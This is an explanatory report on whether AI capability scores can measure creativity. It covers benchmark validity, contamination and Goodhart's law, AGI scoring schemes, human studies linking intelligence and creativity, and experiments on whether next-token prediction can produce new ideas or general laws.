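Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the construct, isolate it from other skills, sample tasks properly, check for contamination, analyse models' mistakes and explain why the result is valid. Their own review involved some judgement, and two people reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences, so it describes academic practice better than it describes companies' internal tests.

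### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues proposed in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that evaluators first decide what they want to claim, then ask what evidence that claim needs. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes this work and shares its premise that stronger claims need more evidence. The table applies this approach to GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

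| Conclusion from a high score on GSM8K | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can work out the answers to these questions | A check that it hasn't memorised them |
| It is good at school arithmetic problems | Similar results on new and reworded questions |
| It reasons well | Agreement with other reasoning tests, and less agreement with tests of knowledge |
| It will find original proofs | A record of models with higher scores going on to find more of them |

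Salaudeen and colleagues also recognised that the people who make claims from a benchmark may not be the people who built it. GSM8K's designers described it as a set of school problems that could help researchers study informal reasoning. Someone who later cites it as proof of general intelligence has to supply additional evidence for that claim.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* asks when evaluators can join two such claims together. One study may connect a benchmark with reasoning, and another may connect reasoning with success at some real task, but the benchmark might still fail to predict that success. Correlations give a simple illustration. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.7 with reasoning ability, and reasoning ability has a correlation of 0.7 with making discoveries. The benchmark's correlation with discoveries must then lie within

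$$0.7 \times 0.7 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.7^2)} = 0.49 \pm 0.51,$$

which is anywhere from −0.02 to 1. It can be as low as zero because the part of reasoning that the benchmark measures may not be the part that helps with discoveries. Only a direct comparison of benchmark scores with discoveries can settle it.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that AI evaluators still pay little attention to construct validity. It cites Meimandi and colleagues, who found that tests of AI agents don't support the productivity claims people base on them.

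### Contamination, saturation and Goodhart's law

A benchmark can become less valid with use. Scores on GSM8K rose over the years, and Bean and colleagues believe that contamination from training data probably contributed, because models scored significantly lower when other researchers tested them on new questions of the same kind. In Messick's terms, contamination makes a test irrelevantly easy, as practice does for the musician.

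Contamination is a particular problem for tests of creativity. A model may also be able to work out an arithmetic answer that it recalls, but it isn't being creative when it recalls someone else's clever idea.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as an example of saturation. GPQA was useful for a long time but no longer separates the leading models. Saturation isn't specific to creativity, but the search for harder tests may bring evaluators closer to measuring creativity. Epoch AI suggests dropping at least one of the old benchmarks' four features: they were text-only, quick for an expert to do, easy to grade and within experts' ability.

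If designers give up easy grading, they can enter models in contests that people already judge, such as those for short stories or conference papers. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad set a precedent by grading AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Designers can also set problems that nobody has solved, if they stop limiting benchmarks to what people can already do.

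Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff on an early example from machine learning, in which many researchers competed to build the best program for classifying irises or mushrooms from standard datasets. Their scores rose with no apparent effect on botany or mycology, so the scores had stopped indicating progress on anything that scientists in those fields needed.

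Goodhart's law affects creativity even if nobody measures it. Suppose an index has no creativity test but has so far risen along with creativity because developers were improving their models across the board. Once customers choose models by the index, developers have a reason to shift their effort to the abilities it tests. The index would keep rising while creativity stalled, and nobody could detect the stall from the earlier correlation.

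Making originality the target can also make the rewarded work less original. If a surprising metaphor gets a high score, developers may train many models to produce similar ones, and it soon stops being surprising. Arithmetic doesn't have this problem, because a correct answer keeps its value even when every model learns it.

### Mitchell's lesson from a horse

Melanie Mitchell regards AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" that may reach the answer a person would, but in a different way. She therefore wants evaluators to borrow from research on babies and animals, where psychologists can't assume that a subject solves a problem as an adult human would. In her August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, she gives the cautionary example of a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s.

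Clever Hans was a horse that tapped out answers to sums with his hoof. He was right so often that asking him more sums would have made the evidence for his ability look stronger. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst instead varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for small movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

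Evaluators can check a language model's score by rewording a problem, or by changing a detail that alters the answer but keeps the familiar wording. These controls are good at exposing scores inflated by something other than the ability being tested. They help less with underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of that ability. For example, many variations on a question with one right answer still don't show whether a model can produce a valuable answer that the examiner didn't expect.

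### One score with a profile behind it

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the convenience of a single number without losing the detail. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analysis of human tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones. *A Definition of AGI* uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total score.

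| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

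The definition specifies types of task instead of a fixed dataset, so evaluators can use the best questions available at the time. This gives some protection against contamination and saturation, but different evaluators may arrive at different scores.

Creativity is not one of the ten abilities. The closest is fluency, a part of memory retrieval that makes up 6 percent of the total score. Its tasks include listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute, suggesting ways to get a reluctant child to school, and drawing many different designs. These resemble tests of divergent thinking, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention originality as well as quantity when describing the scoring. But two of the six fluency tasks are naming objects quickly and listing words that share a feature such as a rhyme, so at most about 4 percent of the total has much to do with creativity.

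On each fluency task, a model gets full marks if it does as well as a typical well-educated adult, so a model that barely reached this level would get the same score as one that surpassed every living writer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got 4 out of 6 for fluency. The tasks for on-the-spot reasoning involve unfamiliar problems, but most of these have a correct solution, and the marks for writing are for clarity and organisation.

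This is a reasonable choice for Hendrycks and colleagues' purpose, since most well-educated adults never produce an idea that is new to history. But a score of 100 percent would not show that a system had the creative ability of an outstanding scientist or artist.

### What averaging hides

Adding up the ten scores lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90 percent and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

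Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an average that penalises uneven profiles. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, it uses

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to the weakest abilities. A system with scores of 90 and 10 has an ordinary average of 50, but its average falls to 30 as $p$ approaches 0 and to 18 when $p$ is −1. A system with two scores of 50 averages 50 for every value of $p$. Fourati takes the mean of the results for all values of $p$ between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from the 58 percent he starts with to 24 percent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

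The size of the drop depends on an arbitrary choice of what number to substitute for zero scores. A single zero would make the result zero for every $p$ of 0 or below, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of the full score. With that floor, GPT-5's average at $p = 0$ is 16 percent, but with a floor of one hundredth it would be about 39 percent. The method shows that GPT-5's abilities are uneven, but it gives no reason to treat 24 percent, rather than 58 percent, as GPT-5's true level of intelligence.

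A stricter average can't account for an ability that nobody has measured. If evaluators added creativity as an eleventh ability and GPT-5 scored zero on it, the ordinary average would fall only from 57 to 52 percent. Fourati's measure would fall much further, but evaluators would first need a valid way to score creativity.

### When an incomplete score is good enough

A score that underrepresents a capability can still be useful to someone who only wants to rank models or predict what they will do. The employer's block test leaves out almost everything about the job, but it works if it predicts who will do the job well. Messick accepts that an influence that would distort a measure of knowledge can be legitimate when the aim is only to predict an outcome that also depends on that influence.

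A measure doesn't have to resemble what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a rising column of mercury doesn't look like heat. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. They came to trust thermometers more than their own skin because different observers got the same reading and the melting points of materials came out nearly constant. Physicists later explained why the mercury expands. People could in principle come to trust prediction loss as a measure of creative ability in the same way, but researchers would first have to show that it agrees, at least roughly, with expert judgements of creative work.

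A score that leaves out creativity can still help rank models by creativity if the two are correlated. If both follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.7, the model with the higher score will also be the more creative one in about 75 percent of randomly chosen pairs. With a correlation of 0.9, the figure rises to 86 percent. That might be good enough for choosing which models to study further, but the score would be little help in choosing between two leading models with nearly equal scores.

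Using a score to forecast ability requires evidence that the relationship between the two will last. Pachocki's proposed limits would work only if perplexity kept falling as models became more capable, even after companies knew that a low value would bring restrictions. Messick also treats the effects of using a score as evidence for or against its validity. On his view, Kaplan's warning that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning is an objection to the validity of that use, even if loss predicts ability well today.

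## In people, does creativity go with general intelligence?

People with higher intelligence scores tend to do slightly better on creativity tests and to have slightly more creative achievements. In the largest reviews of the research, intelligence accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in either. Some of the rest may come from a separate creative ability, and some comes from measurement error, motivation and luck.

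### How psychologists began testing creativity

J. P. Guilford argued in his 1950 presidential address to the American Psychological Association that his field had ignored creativity. Dacey and Madaus (1969) report that he called the neglect "appalling". He had found only 186 titles on the subject among about 121,000 in the main index of psychological publications. Intelligence tests mostly used questions with one right answer, which require what Guilford called convergent thinking. He also wanted tests of divergent thinking, where people produce many different answers to an open question.

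In the best-known divergent thinking task, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object. In one study, participants had two minutes to list original uses for an umbrella. Suppose someone gives the six answers below. The answers and percentages are invented, but the scoring follows common rules.

| Answer | Type of use | People who gave it | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking stick | Support | 30% | 0 |
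| Weapon | Fighting | 25% | 0 |
| Hook for pulling down a branch | Reaching | 8% | 0 |
| Pole for getting a ball off a roof | Reaching | 6% | 0 |
| Lampshade, hung upside down | Lighting | 2% | 1 |
| Frame for climbing beans, with the cloth cut off | Gardening | 1% | 1 |

Fluency is the number of answers, which is 6. Flexibility is the number of different types of answer, which is 5. Originality is 2 if each answer given by fewer than 5 percent of people earns a point. Elaboration measures detail and is also 2, because two answers include an extra detail ("hung upside down" and "with the cloth cut off").

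In 1966, E. Paul Torrance published the most widely used set of such tests, the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. They have a verbal part, with tasks such as improving a toy, and a figural part, in which people turn unfinished lines into drawings. Torrance scored the tests for the same four qualities.

Counting rare answers has two weaknesses. Someone who lists 30 uses will probably hit on a few rare ones by chance, so the originality score partly measures fluency. A useless answer like "eat it" would also earn a point for being rare, although the standard definition of creativity requires value as well as newness. Many researchers now have judges rate the answers instead, often from 1 to 5.

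Creativity tests may not measure a single ability. *Creative Achievement* (Bates, 2026) cites work by Warne and colleagues, who concluded that verbal and figural tests of divergent thinking don't form a coherent construct. If creativity tests correlate only weakly with one another, no other test can correlate strongly with all of them.

### How closely the two scores are related

In 2005, Kyung Hee Kim combined 21 studies of about 45,900 people and found an average correlation of 0.174 between intelligence and divergent thinking. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues combined 112 studies of 34,610 people in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (2021) and found a correlation of 0.25.

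The two scores share 3 percent of their variance (the square of the correlation) by Kim's figure and about 6 percent by Gerwig and colleagues' figure. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 means that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will also score higher on divergent thinking about 58 percent of the time. Someone with an IQ of 130 has a higher IQ than 98 percent of people but could expect to score higher than only about 69 percent on divergent thinking.

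The increase from 0.17 to 0.25 doesn't mean that the relationship grew stronger. Gerwig and colleagues corrected for unreliable tests, and Kim didn't. Random error in the scores lowers correlations, and the standard correction for it is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}},$$

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Typical reliabilities in these studies were 0.78 for divergent thinking and 0.79 for intelligence, so an observed correlation of 0.19 becomes 0.24. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how the abilities are related. The observed one is more relevant to anybody who has to make a decision from actual test scores, errors included.

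The correlation with intelligence also depends on the instructions. It was 0.34 when researchers told people to be creative and scored the originality of their answers, and 0.22 when they asked for as many ideas as possible and counted them. A likely reason is that being original requires people to reject obvious ideas and judge the ones that remain, which takes more reasoning than listing whatever comes to mind.

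Some researchers presented the tasks as a game with no time limit, so that test anxiety wouldn't affect both scores and raise the correlation between them. The correlation was only 0.07, which is not clearly different from zero. Ordinary test conditions may inflate the correlation, but people may also try less hard at a game.

Studies that use several tests each of creativity and intelligence, and estimate what the tests of each ability have in common, often find correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 between the two, and one found 0.63. The low average correlations therefore come partly from narrow tests. But even a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance in creativity unexplained.

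### Does intelligence stop mattering above a certain level?

According to the threshold hypothesis, creativity rises with intelligence only up to a point, usually put at an IQ of 120. If something similar were true of AI models, a general capability score would stop predicting creativity among the strongest models, where people most want to use the score.

Guilford rejected the threshold hypothesis, though it is often credited to him. Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* that he thought a high IQ was almost necessary for strong divergent thinking but didn't guarantee it. People with low IQs would mostly score low on divergent thinking, while people with high IQs would score anywhere from low to high. Average creativity could still rise steadily across the whole IQ range, and Guilford looked for a break in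 that trend and found none.

Researchers have usually tested the threshold hypothesis by splitting people at an IQ of 120 and comparing the correlations in the two groups. This method can produce a threshold where none exists. Suppose the correlation is 0.25 in the whole population and the relationship is a straight line. Only about 9 percent of people have IQs above 120, and their scores are close together, which lowers the correlation in that group. The correlation would be about 0.21 below the cutoff and 0.10 above it.

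In a 2013 study of 297 adults, Emanuel Jauk and colleagues used their data to estimate the IQ threshold above which the link between intelligence and creativity weakens, instead of choosing a cutoff themselves. They used segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the lower scores and another to the higher ones, and finds the meeting point that best matches the data. The threshold was an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas, 100 for producing two original ideas, and 120 for producing many original ideas. They found no threshold for real creative achievement, which rose with intelligence even near the top of the range.

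Later studies have disagreed. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, tested 568 Chinese children and found thresholds at IQs of about 109 for fluency and flexibility and 117 for originality. Weiss and colleagues tested two groups, of 456 and 438 people, and found no threshold with any of three methods. But each group had fewer than 50 people with IQs above 120, so a modest change above that level would have been hard to detect.

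In the largest recent test, *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026) studied 9,358 Hong Kong students in an enrichment programme. They found no significant break at an IQ of 120, but the number of ideas did rise more slowly with IQ above about 102. Ten more IQ points went with about one more use for an object below that point, and about 0.3 more above it. The students' average IQ was about 120, so probably only a tenth of them were below the break. On a measure that penalises complicated models, a line with a break scored only slightly better than a straight one, although a separate test for a break was significant. The study counted ideas but did not measure their originality.

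A few careless participants could create a bend like this. *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* notes that some subjects in threshold studies had measured IQs of about 60. Someone who is distracted or not trying will do badly on both tests, which makes the relationship look steeper at the low end. The breaks also appear anywhere from IQ 85 to 120, which is poor evidence for a fixed limit. The safest reading is that extra intelligence continues to help, perhaps by less and less.

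### Predicting real creative achievement

Divergent thinking tests are useful mainly if they predict creative work outside the laboratory. Researchers usually measure that work with questionnaires. The most common one covers ten fields, including music, invention and cooking, and its items range from having no training in a field to winning awards or publishing work.

Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, combined 30 studies of 21,748 people and found a correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement, with 0.19 for science and 0.09 for the arts. Correcting for unreliable measures would raise the overall figure to about 0.21. Creativity tests don't predict creative achievement much better than intelligence tests do. Bates cites an earlier review by Kim that found correlations with achievement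 of 0.22 for divergent thinking and 0.17 for IQ.

Long follow-ups are a harder test because the scores come decades before the achievements. Karwowski and colleagues describe a study that compared intelligence at ages 11 and 13 with creative achievement at 52. The correlations were 0.05 for one intelligence test and 0.09 for another. Mark Runco and colleagues reported in 2010 on 60 people who had taken Torrance's tests at school about 50 years earlier. Their scores were moderately related to personally important achievements but not to publicly recognised ones.

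Ability tests look better in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which followed Americans who had scored in the top 1 percent in mathematics at about age 13. More than 20 years later, those in the top quarter of this group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to hold patents and to have published scientific papers. This is also evidence against a threshold above which more ability makes no difference, since everyone in the group was far above the proposed level. Karwowski and colleagues left studies of gifted students out of their average.

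These findings are compatible, because a correlation can be small even when an ability makes a large difference to a rare outcome. Suppose 1 percent of a lower-ability group and 4 percent of an equally large higher-ability group earn a patent. People in the higher-ability group are four times as likely to earn one, but the correlation between group and patents is only about 0.10, because nearly everyone in both groups has none. That difference could matter a great deal to someone choosing whom to fund.

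Much of the remaining variation has little to do with ability, because creative achievement can take decades of work and many intelligent people choose to do something else. *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* argues that the effect of intelligence depends on other characteristics, such as openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination.

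### Is there a separate creative intelligence?

The psychologist Robert Sternberg has argued since the 1980s that conventional tests measure only the analytical part of intelligence, and that creative and practical abilities are distinct from it. He calls the combined use of all three "successful intelligence", which EBSCO's reference article describes as adapting to one's environment or changing it. In some of his questions for testing creativity, people complete word analogies as if a strange statement, such as "money falls off trees", were true. In others, they caption cartoons or write stories with titles such as "The Octopus's Sneakers".

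Sternberg's main practical evidence is the Rainbow Project, a study of several hundred American students published in 2006. Adding his measures to the SAT, the standard college admission test, raised the share of variation in college grades that the researchers could explain from about 10 to about 20 percent.

In 2003 Nathan Brody reanalysed earlier data from Sternberg's tests and found that the analytical, creative and practical scores correlated with one another and with conventional intelligence tests, as they would if all three largely reflected the general factor. Sternberg replied that part of this overlap came from using multiple-choice questions for all three. That is plausible, but it would also mean that those questions couldn't show the abilities to be separate. The Rainbow results don't settle the matter either, because adding a range of new tests often improves a prediction,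 and college grades don't measure creative achievement.

Bates offers more direct evidence for a separate trait. He compared identical and fraternal twins (2,141 people) on short ability tests and a questionnaire about creative achievement. General ability explained only about 3 percent of the variation in creative achievement, and most of the genetic influence on achievement was independent of general ability. Achievements in art, science and enterprise also shared a factor unrelated to general ability, so people who achieved more in one of these fields tended to achieve more in the others.

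However, that factor might reflect ambition, energy or openness rather than an ability. These traits could help someone achieve more in several fields without making any single idea better. The ability tests were also brief and fairly unreliable, which would make general ability look less important than it is.

### What carries over to AI models

The human evidence shows that a test score can be a good measure of general ability and still leave most creative achievement unexplained. It doesn't show how much a capability index leaves unexplained in AI models, because a correlation depends partly on how widely the population varies. Suppose intelligence and creativity correlate at 0.25 in one group. If creativity rises with intelligence at the same rate and with the same scatter in a second group, but intelligence varies three times as widely, the correlation there would be 0.61. AI models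 from the past few years range from barely coherent to able to prove open conjectures, so a high correlation across all of them would be unsurprising.

Some of the reasons creativity and general intelligence are only weakly related in people don't apply to models. A model doesn't need to choose a scientific career over a better-paid one, or stay interested in a problem for ten years before anyone sees the result. If motivation and opportunity explain much of why people differ in creative work, such work could follow general ability more closely in AI.

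AI developers can separate abilities that usually develop together in people. They can train a model intensively on problems with checkable answers and do nothing to improve its fiction.

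## Can a system trained to predict produce something new?

A system trained to predict can produce new things, some of them valuable. The arguments against this are most convincing when they concern how rarely a base model produces a good new idea on its own. They are less convincing for a system that generates many candidates and checks them, although a person usually still has to supply the problem.

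A language model can produce any sentence, including new ones, because it gives every possible sequence of tokens a probability above zero. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 can too, but it would write a particular twenty-token sentence only about once in $10^{94}$ tries. The useful question is whether learning to predict makes valuable new ideas probable enough to find.

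### Deutsch's argument about explanations

The physicist David Deutsch believes a computer could be creative. In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, he argues that the laws of physics imply that artificial intelligence is possible. But he objects to the idea that creativity will come from extrapolating better from more data.

Deutsch gives the example of calendars. For decades, every calendar he saw showed a year beginning with 19. Someone extrapolating from those thousands of observations would have expected 19 again on 1 January 2000, but Deutsch expected 20 because he knew how calendars work.

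Deutsch (2019), following the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and using evidence to reject the bad ones, not by deriving theories from the evidence. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, connects this to how scientific theories sometimes predict phenomena nobody has observed. For instance, the tilt of the Earth's axis explains why Europe is cold in January. It also implies that Australia is warm then, which nobody could have extrapolated from European weather records.

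This is a problem for language models because pretraining rewards them for agreeing with what people have already written. If every astronomy text in the training data puts the Earth at the centre of the universe, a model that preferred the correct theory would have a higher loss than one that gave the false claim a high probability.

The calendar example is a stronger objection to crude extrapolation than to prediction in general. The last two digits of the year had been rising by one every January, so a model that had learned to count would also have predicted 2000. Popper's account allows guesses to come from anywhere as long as the criticism is severe, so a model could supply the guesses, and experiments or proof checkers could reject the bad ones.

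Another of Deutsch's arguments is harder to answer. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his reply to a test for general intelligence proposed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Deutsch said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and that science starts with seeing a problem. When a model answers a prompt, a person has usually done both already.

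### Wolf's argument about good students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also focuses mainly on who asks the question. He wrote *The Einstein AI model* in 2025 in response to a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would fit a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf had been an excellent student who could guess what examiners would ask, but when he began a PhD, he was shocked to find that he was an average researcher who struggled to come up with anything that wasn't already in a book.

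Wolf thinks AI developers are building the same kind of student. Their hardest benchmarks consist of questions whose answers somebody already knows, and they don't reward a model for challenging the textbooks. Copernicus had to contradict nearly everything he had read. Biologists had treated CRISPR as a bacterial immune system for years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Wolf also told Fortune (2025) that in discovery and art, people want the most interesting result, which is seldom the most likely one.

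Studies of people support part of this. Intelligence scores explain little of the variation in creative achievement, so a top student may well be a mediocre researcher. But the correlation is slightly positive, which is evidence against Wolf's suggestion that doing well at school can hold a researcher back.

Wolf also wrote that models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, and were mostly filling gaps between things people already knew. AI has since solved open mathematical problems, but Wolf had anticipated something similar. He expected a model to find an unusually elegant proof soon, and said it wouldn't be the kind of breakthrough he meant. He compared it to move 37, a surprising move that the program AlphaGo made against a Go champion in 2016. Wolf considers that move a top student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go, and says an Einstein would have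 invented the game itself.

This is a very high standard, since Wolf thinks such breakthroughs happen once or twice a year in all of science. They resemble what Boden calls changing a conceptual space. Even if Wolf is right that models can't make them, models could still do the exploring and combining that make up most creative work.

### Stanley and Lehman's argument about fixed goals

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue more broadly that pursuing a fixed goal can stop a search from reaching it. For example, a robot rewarded for each step that brings it closer to a maze's exit in a straight line may get stuck in a dead end beside the exit, because the only way out of the dead end leads away from the goal. Similarly, Stanley and Lehman think the early steps toward an ambitious discovery often look nothing like the final result.

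Their main example is Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which Stanley and Lehman co-wrote, describes how it worked. A small neural network drew each picture. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the program altered the parents' networks to make the next generation. Nearly all the pictures such networks can draw are shapeless blobs, but users found thousands of interesting ones without aiming for anything in particular. If a picture of an egg happened to produce something like a teapot, they could start breeding teapots.

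Predicting the next token is a fixed but unusually broad goal, and models trained on it learned translation and arithmetic even though developers hadn't set those as goals. The training goal also doesn't determine how people use the model afterward. For example, a program like Picbreeder could use a language model to suggest variations and let people follow whichever ones interest them.

AI's solutions to open mathematical problems show that a goal set in advance doesn't always prevent discovery. These solutions are still compatible with Stanley and Lehman's argument, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof and doesn't reward attempts for looking close to the answer. The argument applies more strongly to training that rewards every step for resembling a known solution.

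### Why loss barely registers a rare insight

Suppose a text contains one insight in every million tokens, and the insight depends on a single token. An older model gives that token a probability of one in a billion, and a newer model gives it one in a thousand. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by

$$\frac{1}{10^6}\ln\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-9}} = \frac{13.8}{10^6} \approx 0.000014.$$

OpenAI's published losses have three decimal places, so this is about a seventieth of the smallest difference they could show.

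The effect on discovery is large if a computer can check each attempt, because the expected number of tries before the insight appears falls from a billion to a thousand. At 10,000 tokens per try, the older model would have to write 10 trillion tokens, over three times as much text as the Dolma dataset contains, while the newer model would need 10 million.

The example proves that average loss can stay almost the same while a model becomes a million times more likely to have a particular idea, but not that this happens in practice. Whatever makes a model better at rare insights may also make it better at thousands of ordinary predictions, in which case the loss would fall noticeably.

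The example also makes two generous assumptions. One is that the insight appears in the test text, but an idea new to history isn't in any existing text, so loss can't measure its probability. The other is that answers are easy to check. A computer can check a thousand short proofs, but nobody can run clinical trials on a thousand drugs to find the one that works. Without a checker, the newer model produces 999 failures for every success, with no reliable way to tell which is which.

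### Next-token training on open-ended tasks

Experiments can test whether next-token training itself makes new ideas less likely. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed four small tasks based on Boden's accounts of combination and exploration. They knew all of the model's training examples, as they would not with a model trained on the whole web, and they could check each answer automatically.

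One task is modeled on jokes such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers," where the punchline comes last but the writer has to think of it first. A hidden network links parents to their children, and the model is given examples that list two siblings followed by their parent. It has to write new examples that fit the network. Another task asks for triangles, meaning sets of three linked points. The other two ask for lists of links that form a circle or a line when rearranged.

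The score is the share of a model's answers that are correct, different from one another and absent from the training data. Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 80 are correct. If it copied 50 of those from its training data and 10 of the remaining 30 are repeats, it scores 20 percent.

Next-token training encourages a shortcut on the sibling task. When the model predicts the parent, both children are already in its input, so it only needs to find the parent they share. It then has to learn which children go together, instead of learning to choose a parent first and then pick two of its children. With 100 parents of 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings, so learning the pairs takes far more examples.

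Nagarajan and colleagues compared next-token training with training a model to predict all the tokens of an answer at once, without seeing the earlier ones. Adding this second kind of training raised the score of Gemma, a Google language model with 2 billion weights, nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks, mainly because the model copied much less from its training data. The method did little for much smaller models of the same general design. Diffusion models, which fill in a whole sequence gradually, scored up to five times as high as next-token models of similar size.

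They also found a way to get varied answers without choosing improbable tokens. In training, they put a meaningless random string before each example. Afterwards, a new random string led the model to a new answer even when it always chose its most probable token. This weakens the worry that a predictor must give the most likely answer, because the most likely answer changes with the random string.

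These results show that next-token training can be an inefficient way to learn certain creative tasks, but not that it makes them impossible. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more training data, and they limit their claim to models that learn by imitating examples. A reasoning model might avoid the shortcut by writing down the parent before listing the children, though the researchers doubt this would work well when there are too many possibilities to write out.

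### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

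They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, a total of 20 billion tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions in systems it had never seen. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them.

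Vafa and colleagues used a program to find the formula that best fitted the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which gives the same force at any distance. When they repeated the test with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

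They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor, although all three had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law. This was a small test of models that are now old.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and added random noise during training.

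What their models learned then depended on how many earlier positions in the orbit they were given. A model given up to 100 earlier positions learned Kepler's approach. The researchers could read the size and shape of the ellipse from the model's internal values almost perfectly, but recovered the forces less precisely. A model given only the two most recent positions learned Newton's approach, and its internal values matched the true forces with an R-squared of 0.999.

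The model that had learned ellipses predicted the orbits better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the two models by prediction error would therefore have picked the one with the less general theory. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for scientific understanding but not sufficient.

This is good evidence for Deutsch's distinction between predicting and explaining, at least when the data are narrow. Training a model only on orbits does little to favor Newton's law over ellipses. Training it to predict tides and falling apples as well would favor Newton's law more, since one law could then replace several separate rules. Language models train on much broader data, so their training may favor general laws more strongly.

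The repair also depended on human knowledge. Liu and colleagues knew that Newton's laws require only the two latest positions, and they knew to look for forces inside the model. Someone investigating an unknown law would know neither of these things. One alternative is to search directly for short formulas. A version of Case and Danger's puzzle solver did this and rediscovered equations from physics, the life sciences and business in sparse, noisy data.

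### The same picture from two different networks

Two networks can produce the same output in very different ways, and a test of their output can't distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues showed this using a Picbreeder network that draws a skull. The network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the picture. They gave a second network the same structure but random weights, then trained it in the usual way, by gradually reducing its errors, until it drew the same skull.

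Each unit in these networks also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display it as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, the two sides of the skull matched from an early stage, which suggests the network used the same information for both. Changing one weight altered the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appeared only in the final output, and changing any weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way.

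The comparison suggests that a model could have very low loss and still be poor at producing variations on what it has learned. It also fits AI researcher François Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, since the Picbreeder network should be easier to adapt.

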